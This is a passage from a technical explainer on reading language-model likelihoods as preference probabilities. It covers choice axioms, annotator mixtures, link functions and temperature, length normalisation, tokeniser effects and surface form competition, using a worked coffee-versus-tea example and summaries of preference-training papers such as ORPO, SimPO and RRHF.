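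0.40/g + 0.05/h = 1

0.20/g + 0.15/h = 1

The solution is g = 0.5 and h = 0.25, so the true preference probability for coffee in the first city is 0.40/0.5 = 0.80. The raw choices would have given 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. The method requires at least as many places as menu options, and tastes must differ between the places. If the data give g or h an impossible value, such as 1.3, at least one assumption is wrong.

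Researchers may not even know the menus. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) studies what researchers can learn from choices alone in that case. If they know nothing about the menus, a very wide range of preferences fits the data, and the range shrinks as they learn more. One way to express partial knowledge is to give a weight of 1 − ε to a best guess about how menus affect choices and allow anything possible for the remaining ε.

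This problem arises when we treat a language model's likelihoods as evidence of what the writers of its training text preferred. Someone who writes "Coffee" may have been in a café that had no tea. If a quarter of the coffee answers came from such writers, and all the tea answers came from writers who could have had either, the interval would widen to 0.03–0.99. If we knew nothing about which drinks were available, it would be 0 to 1. An experimenter who writes a forced-choice prompt avoids this problem by setting the options.

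### Many writers in one model

A language model learns from many writers with different tastes, and its likelihoods can resemble an average of the writers' likelihoods. Suppose a model mixes two writers with equal weight, and each writer chooses between outputs a and b with probabilities proportional to that writer's own likelihoods for them.

| | Likelihood of a | Likelihood of b | Preference probability for a |
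|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Writer 2 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Model (average likelihoods) | 0.0455 | 0.0095 | 0.83 |

If we picked one of the two writers at random and asked which output they preferred, they would choose each output half the time, since the average of 0.90 and 0.10 is 0.50. The ratio of the model's likelihoods is 0.0455/0.055, or 0.83. Both calculations are correct, and both use the same two writers.

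They differ because the ratio gives more influence to writers who produce a or b often. Writer 1 produces one of the two with probability 0.10, and writer 2 with probability only 0.01. If we see that the model has written either a or b, the odds are ten to one that it was imitating writer 1. The ratio is therefore an average of the two preferences with weights of ten and one:

(10 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.10) / 11 = 0.83.

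The two calculations agree if both writers have the same preference or produce the pair equally often. Otherwise, the calculations can rank the outputs differently. If writer 2 supplied 70% of the mixture, the average preference for a would fall to 0.34, but the likelihood ratio would still be 0.75.

So the choice axiom can hold for every writer and still give the wrong preference probability for a group. How the model handles the prompt determines which figure would predict its own forced choices. A prompt that offers both outputs doesn't indicate which writer to imitate, so a model that first settled on a writer and then answered as that writer would choose output a 50% of the time. We can't tell from the likelihoods whether the model works this way.

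### Two experiments with simulated annotators

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the same distinction by training models on comparisons. To create their two coffee drinkers, they took the two-peaked distribution that a fitted model had recovered from a single annotator and split it in half. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, the iced-coffee drinker's preferences centre on −2.5 and the hot-coffee drinker's on 2.5. The iced-coffee drinker makes 40% of the comparisons and the hot-coffee drinker makes 60%.

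A model fitted to the pooled choices of two coffee drinkers with different favourite temperatures gave lukewarm coffee the highest score, because each drinker preferred it to the other's favourite. Lukewarm coffee therefore won many comparisons without being either drinker's first choice. A model that gives each temperature a single score cannot represent their disagreement.

Dumoulin and colleagues then ran a version with sentences from a large collection of text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens, another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and a third on all sentences shorter than 50 tokens. The short-sentence and long-sentence models acted as annotators. To stop length alone from deciding the comparisons, the researchers divided each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. They drew 32,768 pairs of sentences from the general model and built two datasets:

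- **Annotator mixture:** for each pair, one of the two annotators, picked at random, chose the better sentence.
- **Density mixture:** a single annotator judged every pair, using the average of the two models' likelihoods.

After training on the density mixture, the general model wrote mainly short and long sentences, as it should have. After training on the annotator mixture, it wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. Both datasets used the same two models with equal weights and differed only in whether the averaging came before or after the choice.

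A model trained to predict text from many people is closer to the density mixture, because its likelihoods average over writers. In human preference datasets, each judgement comes from one person, so these datasets are closer to the annotator mixture. We should therefore not expect the model's likelihoods to match pooled human choices, even if the annotators wrote the text themselves.

Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a model with two components, one for each annotator, and could separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice. This required knowing in advance that there were two annotators, and the same method failed with the sentences. They suggest recording who made each judgement, or using information such as age and location where it predicts people's tastes. Their annotators were all simulated, so the experiments show how pooling can mislead but not how much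 it distorts real preference data.

### Preferences and the way a chooser acts on them

With the random rankings, we assume that a chooser takes the option it ranks highest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn without assuming anything about how people act on their preferences. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour.

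Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof is short: for whatever behaviour we observe, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation doesn't help. Applied to someone who picks coffee over tea 80% of the time, the theorem allows explanations such as these:

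- The person likes coffee and usually picks what they like.
- The person dislikes coffee and usually picks what they dislike.
- The person has no preference and picks coffee out of habit.

If "preference probability" means only how often someone chooses coffee, all three have a preference probability of 0.80, and we can measure it by offering the choice. The argument matters when we want to know what the chooser wants, for example to build a machine that helps them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make it fall short by at least half of the maximum possible amount.

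Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the stranger explanations by favouring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. An explanation in which the person has no preferences adds only a few lines to that description, so it is one of the simplest. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few lines, so every sensible explanation has a counterpart with opposite preferences and nearly equal complexity.

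They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than these because it has to specify which behaviours are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to count this as a bias and specify how strong it is for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation might be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Simplicity would then count against the explanation with no preferences, but it would still give us only a slight reason to reject the reversed one.

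People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. For the coffee drinker, assuming that people usually pick what they like rules out the explanation in which the person dislikes coffee.

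Modest assumptions also narrow the interval for the drinks. If we assume only that coffee beats tea at least half the time when another drink comes first, then t is at least 0.5 and the preference probability is between 0.515 and 0.99, which is enough to conclude that the model prefers coffee. We can also adapt Epstein and Patel's method for partial knowledge of menus. If 90% of the choices come from a chooser like Ben, who obeys the choice axiom, and 10% from one with the same likelihoods but any rankings, the interval is 0.72 to 0.82. To justify the 90%, we would need evidence about how the model chooses when offered only the two drinks.

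## Temperature, thresholds and other link functions

Assumptions about a chooser's rankings narrow the preference probability to an interval. Assumptions about the formula itself can narrow it further. Three simple requirements leave only one number free:

1. P(a over b) depends only on the ratio p(a)/p(b).
2. Odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c.
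3. The preference probability rises continuously with the ratio.

Requirement 1 is convenient when two answers begin with the same words. The probability of the shared opening is a factor in both likelihoods, so it cancels in the ratio. We therefore get the same preference probability whether we compare the whole answers or only the parts that differ.

### Deriving the power formula

Write h(r) for the odds of a over b when the likelihood ratio is r. If a is r times as likely as b, and b is s times as likely as c, then a is rs times as likely as c. Requirement 2 therefore says that

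h(rs) = h(r) × h(s).

Logarithms turn the products into sums. Let t be the difference between two log-likelihoods, and let L(t) be the resulting log-odds. Then

L(t + u) = L(t) + L(u).

Adding t to itself n times gives L(nt) = n × L(t), and the same rule read backwards gives L(t/n) = L(t)/n. If we call L(1) β, it follows that L(t) = βt for every fraction t. Continuity extends this to all other numbers, and β must be positive because L is increasing. The log-odds are thus β times the difference in log-likelihoods, so

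P(a over b) = p(a)^β / (p(a)^β + p(b)^β) = σ(β × (log p(a) − log p(b))).

The requirements say nothing about the size of β. The choice axiom and the assumption that sampling is choosing together set β = 1, just as they fixed the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model. Without them, the odds of coffee over tea are 4^β to one:

| β | Odds of coffee over tea | Preference probability for coffee |
|---|---|---|
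| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.94 |
| No upper limit | Grow without limit | Approaches 1 |

We can estimate β from a model's choices. If a model picked coffee in 90% of forced choices, the odds would be 9 and β would be log 9 / log 4, or about 1.6. Some β fits any single pair in which the likelier option wins more often, so we need a second pair to test the formula. If the likelihoods of two other outputs differed by a factor of 16, which is 4 squared, the odds would have to be 9 squared, or 81. If the model picked the likelier output only 95% of the time, the odds would be 19, and no single β would fit both pairs.

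The number 1/β is called the temperature, after a similar setting in programs that sample from language models. The two temperatures have the same effect when the choice is between single tokens. They differ for longer outputs because a sampling program applies the temperature to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at each step. The rescaling depends on the preceding tokens, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two outputs. At a sampling temperature of 2, a model won't necessarily write "Coffee" exactly twice as often as "A pot of green tea".

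### Always choosing the likelier output

In the limit of large β, the chooser always takes the likelier output, however small the difference. Benchmarks that count the likelier sentence as the model's preference use this threshold rule. The rule depends only on the order of the likelihoods, so applying any increasing function to them, such as squaring, doesn't change the choice.

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, show that such choices can be surprisingly informative. They study how to estimate an unknown distribution from n pairs of samples, given which sample in each pair is likelier. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve with a known width and an unknown mean. The likelier of two samples is the one closer to the mean, so each comparison reveals on which side of the pair's midpoint the mean lies. After many comparisons,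 the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint on each side of it.

With a standard deviation of 1 and a thousand pairs, this gap is about 0.0035 wide on average. The average of all 2,000 samples typically differs from the mean by about 0.02. Ten times as many pairs make the gap ten times narrower but reduce the error of the average only by a factor of about three. Jourdan and colleagues prove that, with preferences added, the error falls in proportion to 1/n for bell curves and for Laplace distributions of known width, compared with 1/√n for samples alone. They also prove that no method can improve on 1/n by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

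When the choices instead follow the logistic function with β = 1, the error of the standard estimator still falls only as 1/√n. In theory, using the choices improves the estimate once n is large enough, but in the simulations the estimator that used them did worse than one that ignored them.

The advantage of the threshold rule depends on having a continuous range of possible samples. If the only options are coffee and tea, a threshold chooser always picks coffee, the likelier one, so a hundred more comparisons add nothing to the first. A chooser with β = 1 would pick tea in about 20 of those hundred comparisons, which would show that coffee is about four times as likely. Jourdan and colleagues leave distributions over discrete items, such as a language model's outputs, as an open problem.

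### Normal noise and other links

A link function turns a difference between two scores into a preference probability. The logistic function is the most common one in this field, but Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study links in general. They require only that a link g is smooth, rises from 0 to 1, and satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1. Every such link has its own rule for chains:

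P(a over c) = g(g⁻¹(P(a over b)) + g⁻¹(P(b over c))).

Here g⁻¹ converts a preference probability back into a difference of scores. For the logistic function, this rule is the multiplication of odds.

Thurstone's model uses normal noise instead of Gumbel noise, which gives the probit link. If the noise on each drink has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of √2. The preference probability for coffee is then Φ(1.39/√2) = Φ(0.98) = 0.84, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

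The probit link meets requirements 1 and 3 but not 2. If a third drink is a quarter as likely as tea, tea also beats it with probability 0.84. Multiplying the odds would then give coffee a preference probability of 0.963 over the third drink, but the probit link gives 0.975.

Most of the difference between 0.84 and the earlier 0.80 comes from the amount of noise, since standard Gumbel noise has a variance of about 1.64. With a variance of 1 on each drink, the shape of the noise matters little:

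| Noise | Preference probability for coffee |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 |
| Gumbel | 0.86 |
| Exponential | 0.88 |

Doubling the standard deviation of the normal noise has a much larger effect, lowering the preference probability to 0.69. The shape of the noise matters more when one output is much more likely than the other. If a is a thousand times as likely as b, b wins about once in a thousand comparisons with standard Gumbel noise, but about once in 14,000 with normal noise of the same variance.

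Chained preferences are also sensitive to small errors when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a beats b with probability 0.99 and b beats c with probability 0.02, multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.67 that a beats c. If the first probability is 0.98 instead, the result drops to 0.50. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every link function meeting their conditions can amplify small errors in this way, and that the amplification has no upper limit.

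We could also estimate the link from data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes alternating between fitting a score for each option and fitting an increasing curve that turns score differences into probabilities. If we use a language model's log-likelihoods as the scores, we only need to fit the curve. A fitted logistic curve with a slope parameter of 1 would support the normalised likelihood ratio, while another slope parameter would support a different β.

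### Odds in place of likelihoods

Dropping requirement 1 allows many more formulas. Economists face a similar choice when they model contests, in which each contestant's chance of winning depends on everyone's effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025), which builds on axioms from Skaperdas, assumes that more effort always improves a contestant's chances and that Luce's choice axiom holds. Together these assumptions imply that each contestant's strength in Luce's formula is an increasing function of their own effort, but they don't determine which function.

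When likelihoods replace effort, f(p) = p gives coffee a preference probability of 0.80. The function f(p) = e^p is also increasing, but it gives 0.51 because the result depends on the difference between the likelihoods, which is only 0.03.

Another option is f(p) = p/(1 − p), the odds that the model produces an output rather than anything else. The odds are 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417, for coffee and 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, for tea. They give a preference probability of 0.80, which matches the plain ratio to two decimal places. For longer outputs, 1 − p is so close to 1 that the two formulas give nearly the same result.

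Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, use the odds ratio to train language models on pairs of responses. They found that training a model only on the preferred responses also raised the likelihoods of the rejected ones. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, therefore adds a term to the training objective that rewards a high odds ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one.

ORPO, however, takes the odds of a per-token average, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, rather than of the raw likelihood. For long responses this average is far larger than the likelihood, so taking odds noticeably changes the preference probability. If two responses have averages of 0.6 and 0.3, the plain ratio gives the first a preference probability of 0.67, and the odds ratio gives it 0.78.

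The averages also change what the odds mean. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate a response than not. This is true of odds computed from a likelihood, but not of ORPO's odds, which are computed from an average. A 200-token response with an average of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 under ORPO, though its likelihood is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Models trained with ORPO did well on tests of instruction following, which is evidence that the formula is useful in training, but not that people choose between responses by their odds.

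Some training formulas don't produce preference probabilities. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compares ORPO with several similar methods, including SimPO, which subtracts a fixed margin from the difference in scores. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.5, raw log-likelihoods would give 0.71 for coffee over tea and 0.13 for tea over coffee. These add up to 0.84 instead of 1, so they can't be how often someone prefers each drink. The margin still makes sense in training, because it pushes the model to score the preferred answer clearly higher than the other.

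### A general family of scores

Dumoulin and colleagues bring many of these formulas together by giving each output y the score

z(y) = f(y) × log p(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0,

and setting P(a over b) = σ(z(a) − z(b)). In this formula, f and g are functions of the output, and g is not a link. The plain ratio has f = 1 and g = 0, and the power formula has f = β and g = 0. Length normalisation sets f to one divided by the number of tokens, and comparisons with a reference model put that model's log-likelihood into g.

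The family is too broad to determine a preference probability without further assumptions. For example, adding log 4 to tea's score would make the two drinks equally preferred. But Theorem 2 extends Theorem 1 to every member of the family: a model fitted to an annotator's choices can recover the annotator's implicit preference distribution p*, as long as the annotator and the model use the same f and g and every pair has some chance of appearing.

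To see why, write π for the fitted model's likelihoods. A perfect fit makes the difference between any two scores the same for the model and the annotator. The g terms cancel, so for some constant C,

f(y) × (log π(y) − log p*(y)) = C for every output y.

If C were positive, π(y) would be greater than p*(y) for every output, which is impossible because both distributions sum to one. C can't be negative for the same reason. It must be zero, so π and p* are equal.

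The odds ratio is not in this family. Its score is log p(y) − log(1 − p(y)), so with f = 1 we would need g(y) = −log(1 − p(y)). This g depends on p, but Theorem 2 requires g to be the same for the annotator and the model even before their distributions match. The conclusion still holds for the odds ratio because log-odds also rise with p. If the model's odds were higher than the annotator's by the same factor for every output, all its likelihoods would be higher too, which is impossible because both sets of likelihoods sum to 1.

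Developers can use the wrong f without noticing. Suppose an annotator chooses with β = 1 and picks coffee over tea at odds of four to one, but the developers assume β = 2. The fitted model will match the annotator's odds exactly, yet its likelihoods for coffee and tea will differ by a factor of only two. If the developers assume some other value of β, the fitted likelihoods will be proportional to p* raised to the power 1/β.

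The result can be much worse if the annotator uses a different kind of rule. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object. The model gave probabilities to 12 possible outcomes, and in new layouts its estimates of the total probability of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons from a judge that always preferred the outcome closer to what actually happened, and fitted these comparisons with the normalised likelihood ratio.

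The additional training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated conditions. An outcome that never occurs can still win comparisons by resembling what happened, and the formula turns those wins into probability. Shi and colleagues calculated the best possible fit beforehand and found the same problem, so more comparisons would not have solved it. When they used a formula that accounted for the judge's rule, the same comparisons left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. They tested only one task and one small model, but the best possible fit does not depend on the model.

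### Recovering a distribution when the noise is uncertain

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use comparisons to estimate what an expert believes. For example, the expert might judge which of two settings for an algorithm will work better, and they use such judgments to estimate a continuous distribution p over all settings. They assume that the expert's utility is log p plus noise. In their main version, this is Gumbel noise multiplied by a noise level s = 1/β.

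An expert's comparisons identify p exactly only if we know both the shape of the noise and its level, s. Squaring p and rescaling it to sum to one would double every difference in log p, but doubling s would cancel this and leave the expert's choice probabilities unchanged. The problem is easier with a language model, because we already know p and can use the choices to estimate β.

When s is known, the method starts from the winners of the comparisons. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, the density of winners at x is proportional to the average of P(x over x′) over all possible opponents x′. Winners are more common where p is high, but their density is not p itself. Differentiating its logarithm shows how the two are related:

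slope of log p at x = τ(x) × slope of the log density of winners at x,

τ(x) = s × average of P(x over x′) / average of P(x over x′) × P(x′ over x).

Near a high peak of p, x wins almost every comparison, so the second average is small and τ is large. The density of winners is nearly flat there, and the method has to steepen it considerably to recover p.

Mikkola and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts, with 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On five distributions with two or four dimensions, its error on the main measure was at most half that of an earlier method. With 16 dimensions, the error fell only from 5.50 to 5.00.

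They also asked Claude 3 Haiku to make 220 comparisons between descriptions of Californian houses. The distribution recovered from its answers had an average house age of 27.6 years, close to the 28.6 years in census data. But its average local population was about 3,000, compared with 1,400 in the census data. Since nobody knows what distribution the model's answers should reveal, the gap could come from the model's beliefs or from the method.

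In a further test, the researchers still assumed Gumbel noise with s = 0.78 but changed the simulated expert's actual noise. Switching to normal noise with the same s made little difference. Raising the Gumbel noise level to 5 increased the error from 0.37 to 0.60 for a crescent-shaped distribution, but only from 0.39 to 0.45 for a ring-shaped one.

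## Corrections for length and for different wordings of one answer

Coffee stays ahead of tea at every value of β. But the likelihood of "A pot of green tea" is a product of six token probabilities, while that of "Coffee" is a product of only two, so tea's length puts it at a disadvantage.

Longer answers can be at an enormous disadvantage. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence 1% of the time and a forty-token sentence 99% of the time. If ten tokens are plausible at each position, there are 10¹⁰ short sentences and 10⁴⁰ long ones. If all sentences of the same length are equally likely, each short one has a likelihood of 10⁻¹² and each long one about 10⁻⁴⁰. In every pair of one short and one long sentence, the normalised likelihood ratio then gives the short sentence odds of 10²⁸ to one, although the model writes short sentences only 1% of the time. These odds correctly describe how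 often the model would sample one particular sentence relative to the other, but they are misleading as a measure of preference.

Dumoulin and colleagues measured the effect with the three language models they had trained on sentences of different lengths. They drew sentences from the general model and calculated the average preference probability for a short sentence (at most 20 tokens) over a long one (at least 30), with and without a correction for length.

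| Sentences in the model's training | Plain ratio | Length-normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All lengths below 50 tokens | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 30 to 50 tokens | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The plain ratio implies that a model trained only on long sentences prefers short ones 97% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues call this unrealistic, since nobody should prefer a shorter sentence just because fewer short sentences exist. They add that real human preference datasets lean slightly towards longer responses.

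### Dividing by the number of tokens

The correction in the last column divides each log-likelihood by the output's number of tokens. Writing |a| for the number of tokens in a,

P(a over b) = σ(log p(a)/|a| − log p(b)/|b|) = p(a)^(1/|a|) / (p(a)^(1/|a|) + p(b)^(1/|b|)).

The quantity p(a)^(1/|a|) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "Coffee" it is the square root of 0.04, which is 0.20. For "A pot of green tea" it is the sixth root of 0.01, which is 0.46. The preference probability for coffee is therefore 0.20/0.66, or 0.30, so tea now has the higher preference probability.

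Sentence length affects a model's scores even after length normalisation. The model trained on short sentences still scores them higher almost every time. The model trained on long sentences probably gives the end token a tiny probability early in a sentence. In the plain product, the many extra factors of a longer sentence outweigh that small probability, but it greatly lowers an average over a few tokens.

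*LUMOS* (2026), a method for tracing what a model knows back to its training data, treats an answer's length-normalised probability as the model's relative preference for that answer. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the normalised score in training. It ranks several responses to a prompt and, whenever a worse response has a higher average log-likelihood than a better one, penalises the model by the gap between the two averages. In the drinks example, the penalty would be 1.61 − 0.77 = 0.84 if the annotators preferred coffee and zero if they preferred tea. RRHF needs no link function because it never turns the scores into preference probabilities.

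*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) does use the logistic link. It multiplies the average log-likelihoods by β, usually set between 2 and 2.5, and subtracts a margin from their difference. With β = 2 and no margin, coffee would get 0.16. When Meng, Xia and Chen used the sum instead of the average, the trained model wrote longer but worse responses. They explain that whenever annotators prefer the longer response, training on the sum has to inflate that response's probability to make up for its length. SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses. The two methods also differ in other ways, including SimPO's margin and lack of a reference model, so the whole gain can't be attributed to averaging.

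Evaluations differ in whether and how they correct for length. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand sentences such as "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" by comparing the length-normalised log-likelihoods of a plausible and an implausible continuation. Many of its pairs contain the same words in a different order. When both texts have the same number of tokens, n, length normalisation is the power formula with β = 1/n and can't change which one scores higher. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw likelihoods for a grammar test, divides by the number of characters for five other benchmarks, and uses pointwise mutual information for another three.

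### Objections and replies

The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose another tokeniser splits "Coffee" into "Cof" and "fee" but treats "pot of" and "green tea" as single tokens. Coffee then has three tokens and tea has four, including the end tokens. If the likelihoods stay the same, the preference probability for coffee rises from 0.30 to 0.52. Leaving out the end token also changes the preference probability. If the end token had a probability of 0.9 after each drink, leaving it out under the original tokeniser would lower the preference probability for coffee from 0.30 to 0.10.

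Dividing a text's log-probability by its number of tokens can make the text look more probable than it should when the tokeniser splits it finely. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes this happening when a model meets a script it has never seen, which the tokeniser breaks into many small pieces. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found a similar problem in tests of subject-verb agreement. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average than their one-token plurals, which suggests that the correction is too strong. One reason may be that the first half of a word makes the second half easy to predict. If the two halves have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, their geometric mean is about 0.10, which is higher than the 0.05 of a one-token verb that is actually five times as likely.

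Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoids counting tokens. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, uses this method to compare models whose tokenisers differ. "Coffee" takes 6 bytes and "A pot of green tea" takes 18, which gives coffee a preference probability of 0.43. Tea is still preferred, but less strongly, because dividing by larger numbers shrinks the difference between the scores. Counting in units of three bytes would return the probability to 0.30. The choice of unit therefore acts like a temperature, and the likelihoods don't determine which unit to use. Dividing by bytes also affects languages unequally, since a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one.

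Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bytes don't remove the tokeniser's influence either. They consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Averaged over tokens, all texts score the same, so this model has no preferences. Averaged over bytes, texts that the tokeniser packs into fewer tokens score higher, although the model has learned nothing. They prove that no measure for comparing models can have all three of these properties:

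- Only the true distribution gets the best expected score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models with different tokenisers tie.

The choice of length normalisation may matter little in practice. *SimCT* (2026), which trains one model to imitate another with a different tokeniser, compared three options for scoring short stretches of text. Averaged over four benchmarks, the trained models scored 32.0 without normalisation, 32.8 when dividing by the number of tokens and 32.2 when dividing by the number of bytes.

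A deeper objection is that, unlike the plain ratio, the length-normalised ratio doesn't correspond to any known way of sampling from the model. The geometric means are not probabilities of anything. In the example with ten-token and forty-token sentences, they sum to about 10³⁹ instead of one. If we divided them by this total and sampled from the result, short sentences would fall from 1% of the output to less than one in 10³⁰.

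The odds still multiply along a chain, so the formula is a Bradley-Terry model with geometric means as strengths. But the preference probability no longer depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, so a shared opening doesn't cancel. If both drinks followed the same four-token opening, and the model was certain to write that opening, the preference probability for coffee would rise from 0.30 to 0.48.

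Meng and colleagues reply that the average log-likelihood is close to the quantity that guides generation. Beam search extends several candidate outputs in parallel and commonly ranks them by this average. The order of the scores therefore relates to a real way of producing text, but this doesn't explain why the scores should give a particular preference probability, such as a 30% chance of choosing coffee.

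The formula also assumes that preference depends on the average log-likelihood per token. Suppose two 200-token answers differ in a single digit, and the wrong digit is a thousand times less likely than the right one. The plain ratio gives the correct answer a preference probability of 0.999, but the length-normalised ratio gives it 0.51. A reader who noticed the error would probably prefer the correct answer more strongly than 0.51 implies.

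Theorem 2 supports the formula for annotators who choose by length-normalised likelihoods, though whether any do is an empirical question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) offers a different justification. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens is a rough guide to how improbable a text would be without the prompt. On this view, dividing by length crudely measures how much the prompt raises the text's probability.

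### The red bus and the blue bus

"A pot of green tea" is also only one way to suggest tea. Suppose all answers that suggest coffee have a total likelihood of 0.05, and all those that suggest tea a total of 0.15. The model's answer is then three times as likely to suggest tea as coffee, although "Coffee" is four times as likely as "A pot of green tea".

Economists call this difficulty the red bus and blue bus problem, which *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) traces to Debreu in 1960 and McFadden in 1974. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus. A red bus then becomes available that is identical except for its colour. The choice axiom keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, and the traveller doesn't care about colour, so all three options get a probability of 1/3, down from 1/2 for the car. More plausibly, the traveller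 would first choose between car and bus and then pick a bus at random, which gives 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists near-duplicates like this, which are very common in text, among the additions that change the ratios of people's choices. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. The choice axiom implies that adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" makes people less likely to choose "dog", although it shouldn't.

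A language model's menu of all outputs contains every bus in every colour. When we remove all but two wordings, the choice axiom keeps the odds between those two wordings. A chooser who decides on the drink first would instead give each drink's full probability to whichever wording remains. For such a chooser, the axiom applies to meanings. Writing A for the set of all outputs with the same meaning as a, and B for those with the same meaning as b,

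P(a over b) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

where p(A) is the sum of the likelihoods of all the outputs in A. For the drinks this is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

Schaeffer and Koyejo divide the log-likelihood of a correct answer into three parts, which show where the difference between 0.80 and 0.25 comes from. Applied to the drinks, the parts are the probability of suggesting either drink, the probability of this drink given that it is one of the two, and the probability of this wording given the drink:

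| Output | Either drink | This drink | This wording | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| "A pot of green tea" | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.067 | 0.01 |

The plain ratio is the product of the last two parts. The odds are three to one in favour of tea as a drink, but the coffee answer's wording is twelve times as probable as the tea answer's, so the plain ratio gives odds of four to one (12/3) in favour of coffee.

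Summing also removes much of the bias against long answers, because an idea that takes many words to express usually has many possible wordings, and the total includes the tiny likelihood of each. We can estimate the totals without listing the wordings by sampling a thousand answers and counting how many suggest each drink. This works even when the answers are whole paragraphs and no two are worded the same.

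Without a correction, the normalised likelihood ratio favours short outputs when we read preferences from a finished model, but it can favour long ones when developers train a model to match people's choices. Xu, Dong and colleagues suppose that 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. If developers fit the ratio to these preferences, each wording of the popular idea ends up 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The model then expresses the popular idea only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Because longer ideas tend to have more wordings, Xu, Dong and colleagues expect this kind of training to push models towards long messages.

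### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues called the split of probability between different wordings of one answer surface form competition. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-3, which people at the time tested on multiple-choice questions by comparing the likelihoods of the listed answers. One question asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option was "Whirlpool bath", but a model would give much of the probability to "Bathtub", which wasn't on the list. GPT-3 also correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

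To test whether competition between wordings was causing the errors, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about cause and effect. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because", they compared how likely the statement that the bar closed was after each reason. The model then scored the same text for every option, so no wordings competed. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the original ending about 55 times less likely, but made almost no difference after the reversal. They concluded that competition was the main cause of the errors. Their overall results support this only weakly, because accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, fell for three and stayed the same for one. However, the reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

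In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition could change the result. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for other wordings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their total with "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55. For the drinks, the gap is 0.03 and the remainder is 0.95, so competition could easily reverse the result.

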